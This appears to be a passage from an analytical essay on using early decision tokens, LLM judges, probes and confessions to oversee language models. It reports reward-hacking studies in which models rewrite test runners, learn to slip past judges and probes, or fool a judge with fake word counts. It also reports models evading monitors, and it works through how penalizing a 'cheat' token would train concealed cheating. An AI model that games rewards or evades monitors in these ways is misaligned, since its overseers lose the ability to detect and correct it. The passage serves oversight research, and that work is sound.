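The evidence on faithfulness is indirect. It comes from measuring how much the explanation changed when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same, on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. The reported values of about 0.75 to 0.81 would make two explanations of the same verdict closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is hard to believe. The values were much lower with padding, at 0.08 to 0.11 for locked evidence and 0.14 to 0.18 for direct verdicts. Less change is reassuring, but a stable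 explanation can still misstate the reason for a verdict.

### When someone else supplies the verdict

A judge can also receive a verdict from outside, for example when a grading system carries over the score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

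Telling the judge to reason first didn't help. On one summarization task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.63 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before scoring. As with the structured judges, the reasons may not have come first, because the required output format listed the score before the rationale and the replies were only about 51 tokens longer than usual.

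A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. GPT-4.1 classified each message either with no earlier label or with a wrong one. Kapetanovic and colleagues report separate results for messages that an older classifier had labeled correctly and incorrectly, and combining the two groups gives the accuracy on all 441.

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label | Loss |
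|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 39.7% | 9.1 points |
| Reason first | 52.4% | 42.4% | 10.0 points |
| Warning to ignore earlier labels | 51.9% | 48.3% | 3.6 points |

Asking GPT-4.1 for reasons first made it slightly more accurate but didn't reduce the wrong label's influence on it. The warning worked better here, but the score on the summarization task still dropped by 0.46, so the warning isn't a dependable fix.

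A wrong label in the prompt is a much weaker intervention than a forced verdict token, because the model still chooses its own verdict. Among messages that the older classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's verdict matched the wrong label 18.7 percent of the time when the prompt included that label and 11.4 percent when it didn't, so the model rejected most of the wrong labels it was shown. If the developer had forced the wrong verdict as the first token, the model could only have contradicted it later in the text.

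### Reasoning and consistent judgments

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without checking which verdicts were right. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair twice, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. When one model had written all six answers, so that they were similar in quality, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25 percent of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on 57 percent.

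The model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, though they describe the gain as minor. Every setting allowed some reasoning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about giving a verdict with no reasoning.

Writing the grading criteria in advance had a larger effect. The judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. This reduced the rate of inconsistent pairs by 16.1 percent and contradictions across the whole set, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

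Changing the criteria to suit the answers is close to what critics mean by rationalization. A fixed rubric limits it much as locked evidence does, by settling part of the reasoning before the verdict and preventing the judge from revising it afterwards, which an instruction to "reason first" doesn't do. Across the 13 models, those that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. But the study did not test faithfulness. A judge could apply the same rubric to every pair and still prefer an answer for a reason that isn't in the rubric.

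## What an overseer can learn from an early decision

An overseer can use a decision token without trusting the reasons that follow it. The overseer is a person or program that watches a model's outputs and steps in when something looks wrong. The token always comes in the same place, so a program can find it without interpreting any text. The overseer can read the token's probability after one run of the network over the prompt, before the model has written anything a user or tool could act on. The token also stays in the log, where an overseer can later compare it with what the model did.

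### The information in one token

A choice among n tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits. Jain and colleagues' largest set had six tokens, five for kinds of refusal and one for responding, so the limit was log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A model would reach this limit only if it used all six equally often, and an overseer usually learns much less. In Jain and colleagues' test, 78 percent of the outputs were refusals, so without seeing the tokens, an overseer would have 0.77 bits of uncertainty about whether each output was a refusal. The refuse or respond token, which disagreed with the text in about 5 percent of cases, reduced that uncertainty by 0.49 bits.

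An overseer can learn more from the probability of the decision token than from the token alone. With a threshold of 0.5, refusal probabilities of 0.02 and 0.48 both produce "respond", but an overseer who can see the probabilities could send only the second case to a human reviewer.

Even the probability covers only the options the developer listed. A coding agent that must choose between "answer" and "use tool" has no option for signaling that it will use the tool to delete the tests it is failing. The token also doesn't show why the model chose it. One model might emit "respond" to a question about picking locks because it classified the user as a locksmith, and another because it failed to detect any risk.

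### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Most models have no decision token, but the probabilities of their first ordinary token can serve a similar purpose. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, collected about 3,000 chats, each of which was a harmful request, thanks, a greeting or ordinary conversation. For each chat, they recorded the probability of every possible first token of the reply, then predicted the chat's kind from the three chats with the most similar probabilities. The predictions were right 99.4 to 99.7 percent of the time for three small models and 99.8 percent for two reasoning models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where only the 20 most probable tokens were available, accuracy was 97.4 and 97.9 percent.

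These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Prompts were labeled by type, so every harmful request counted as a refusal, whatever the model wrote. The classifier could therefore score well partly by recognizing harmful prompts, which was easy here. Some of its apparent mistakes may also have been correct. For example, "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence attached, was labeled as ordinary conversation but landed near the refusals, and a model can't carry out that request. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe provides better evidence, though the demonstration was small. When a system prompt forbade the recipe, the first-token probabilities moved towards those of the refusals, although the request was the same.

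Kainan and Zychlinski gave the reasoning models an empty reasoning block, so their result applies to replies written without reasoning. The first token of real reasoning is much less useful to an overseer. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" 99.89 percent of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think does so 99.52 percent of the time. The first token therefore carries only about 0.01 bits of information for Qwen and 0.04 bits for OLMo. A developer who wants a readable decision in that position has to train the model to put one there.

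### How much of a reply is enough

An overseer could also wait for part of the reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. A language model judged the replies, counting a reply as harmful if it complied with a malicious request. About 53 percent of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 8.5 percent got a harmful reply from any of the models, and just 18 prompts got one from all seven.

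Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with complete replies, then tested them on less text. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the classification threshold changes. Random guessing would score about 0.04, because 3.6 percent of the replies were harmful.

| Classifier | Prompt alone | Prompt and full reply |
|---|---|---|
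| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Given the first 30 percent of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 percent of their full-reply scores. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10 percent. The prompt-only scores may be too low, since none of these classifiers had trained on prompts alone.

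The difference matters a lot when harm is rare. Out of 10,000 replies, 356 of them harmful, Llama Guard would catch about 312 with the full text and raise about 104 false alarms. LAYA, which had the highest AUPRC from the prompt alone, would catch about 219 and raise about 239 false alarms. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stops replies partway, so they can't say how much harmful text would get out before it stopped a reply.

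A decision token comes before any of the reply, but the prompt-only scores don't limit how well it can work, because the model that will answer computes the token, whereas a prompt classifier has to guess how that model will behave. But a model emits "respond" before a harmless poem as well as before instructions for a bomb, so an overseer trying to find harmful replies would have to look for "respond" after a request that seems malicious. This should produce fewer false alarms than blocking every such request, because at least 93 percent of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. It would still flag the safe replies that weren't refusals.

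*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) instead trains a model to emit a special token at any point in a harmful continuation, and reports that this works even when an attacker writes the start of the reply. A token that can appear only at the start would offer little protection in that case, because the attacker could supply "respond".

### Compared with probes and reasoning text

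A probe requires access to the model's activations, but the model doesn't have to state its decision. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how well different monitors could predict whether a reasoning model would answer a harmful request safely. On three sets of requests, a linear probe reached F1 scores of 69 to 74 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning text, scored 51 to 55 percent. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. They said afterwards that they had paid attention to irrelevant features such as length.

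On two other models, the probe still had the highest F1, but a classifier that checked each paragraph of the reasoning for harmful content had a higher AUPRC, slightly on one model and clearly on the other. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether a reply that the model would write up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

How far ahead of the text a probe can predict the answer depends on the task. Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for a final answer in the reasoning so far. On the recall questions, their probe could predict the answer long before Gemini could find it in the text. On the graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, the probe was no better than a baseline that used only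 text, but by the end its AUC was 0.976. The activations gave little sign of the decision until the reasoning was nearly over, so a token at the front would presumably have had to force that decision.

OpenAI's evaluations provide a common scale for such signals. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use a measure of monitorability called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it in its simplest form:

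g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and specificity is how often it correctly clears a case when the property is absent. In Jain and colleagues' counts, the refuse token detects 95.7 percent of refusals and clears 90.5 percent of non-refusals, for a score of 0.87. A monitor that always predicts "refusal" scores 0, because it clears nothing.

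That high score is for an easy question. Some of OpenAI's tests add a hint to the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence on the answer. A token that states the answer would look the same whether the model had worked it out or copied the hint. The monitor could tell the difference only from the reasoning text, and only if the model wrote down how it got the answer.

Guan and colleagues argue that reasoning can be fully monitorable without being fully faithful. A model that multiplies long numbers may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. A decision token is an extreme case because it leaves out the whole calculation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text contains everything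 a person would need to reach the same output). A decision token is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage.

Reasoning text may be becoming a less reliable signal. OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability decreased substantially from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. It also said in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of how well it can control the content of its reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

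Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that the ability to add material to the reasoning or change its style mostly went with higher monitorability, while the ability to leave things out often went with lower monitorability. A decision token has the advantage of not depending on legible reasoning, but a model that can keep something out of its reasoning could presumably also emit a misleading token.

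### Penalizing the token

Suppose a coding model begins each answer with "solve" or "cheat". Passing the tests earns 3 points, cheating always passes them, and an honest attempt passes 35 percent of the time. To discourage cheating, the developer subtracts 3 points whenever the model emits "cheat". The expected rewards are then:

- 0 for "cheat" followed by cheating
- 1.05 for "solve" followed by an honest attempt
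- 3 for "solve" followed by cheating

Training would favour the last of these. The developer would see the "cheat" token disappear and might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

No published experiment appears to have tested this with a penalty on a decision token. The closest case is AutoThink, a hybrid model that was rewarded more for direct answers and learned to reason at length in answers it had marked as direct. There is better evidence on penalties based on other monitors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the function that runs the tests, and penalized it whenever a probe or a language-model judge detected cheating. In most runs the model still learned to cheat.

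The model also learned to get past whichever monitor was used. With the judge, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent. With the probe, the model first used kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, the model's internal representations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the cheating.

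Wong and colleagues then simulated weaker monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. With the 90 percent monitor, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

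This is discouraging for a penalized decision token, whose mistakes are systematic. The model had to learn what made cheating look innocent to get past the judge, whereas it could avoid a penalty on "cheat" just by emitting a different token.

A developer could instead reward the model when its token is accurate. If a token that matches the behaviour earns an extra point, announced cheating earns 4 points in the example above, concealed cheating 3 and an announced honest attempt 2.05. The model would still cheat, but its token would disclose this, provided that the developer can check the match and never uses the token to lower the reward. OpenAI applies a similar principle to "confessions", reports that a model writes after its answer. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest*, OpenAI scores confessions only on honesty and does not penalise the model for what it admits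 in them.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task required sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The model's confessions, scored by the same judge, still became more accurate, eventually approaching 100 percent. Barak and colleagues attribute this to a specific failure being easier to admit than to deny convincingly, and to the admission being easier for the judge to verify.

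The result may not fully apply to a decision token. A confession comes after the behaviour, so the model can make it accurate only by changing the confession. With a token at the start, the model could also earn the extra point by changing its behaviour to match the token, even when the token was a poor choice. In many of OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor also did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some the confession helped.

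Developers can also train against a signal by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the affected models' reasoning could mislead observers, and that later models trained on it could inherit the problem. A decision token is more exposed to this mistake than reasoning text because it is part of the output that a reward model normally scores. A developer could delete the token before scoring, but then the reward would not depend on whether the text matches the token, and the two could stop matching.

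### What explanations add to a verdict

Since a token gives no reasons, an overseer might want an explanation as well, even an imperfect one. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help. They showed another language model a question and the answer that the tested model gave, then asked it to predict the tested model's answer to a slightly different question. This is roughly the position of an overseer who has only a verdict token. The predictor then tried again with the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

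gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 30 percent, because accuracy has risen by 9 of the 30 points left to a perfect score. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The order of answer and explanation varied at random, so the benefit doesn't come only from explanations written before the answer.

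Any plausible explanation might have helped, so Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The tested models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack, though the other models' explanations provided most of the benefit. The tasks gave the models no clear incentive to mislead. The gains are also averages, and the gain on the moral dilemmas was only 6 percent.

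In one of those dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained its choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The explanation had led every predictor to the wrong answer. From a log of the two verdicts alone, an overseer could have seen that the model spared the women both times.
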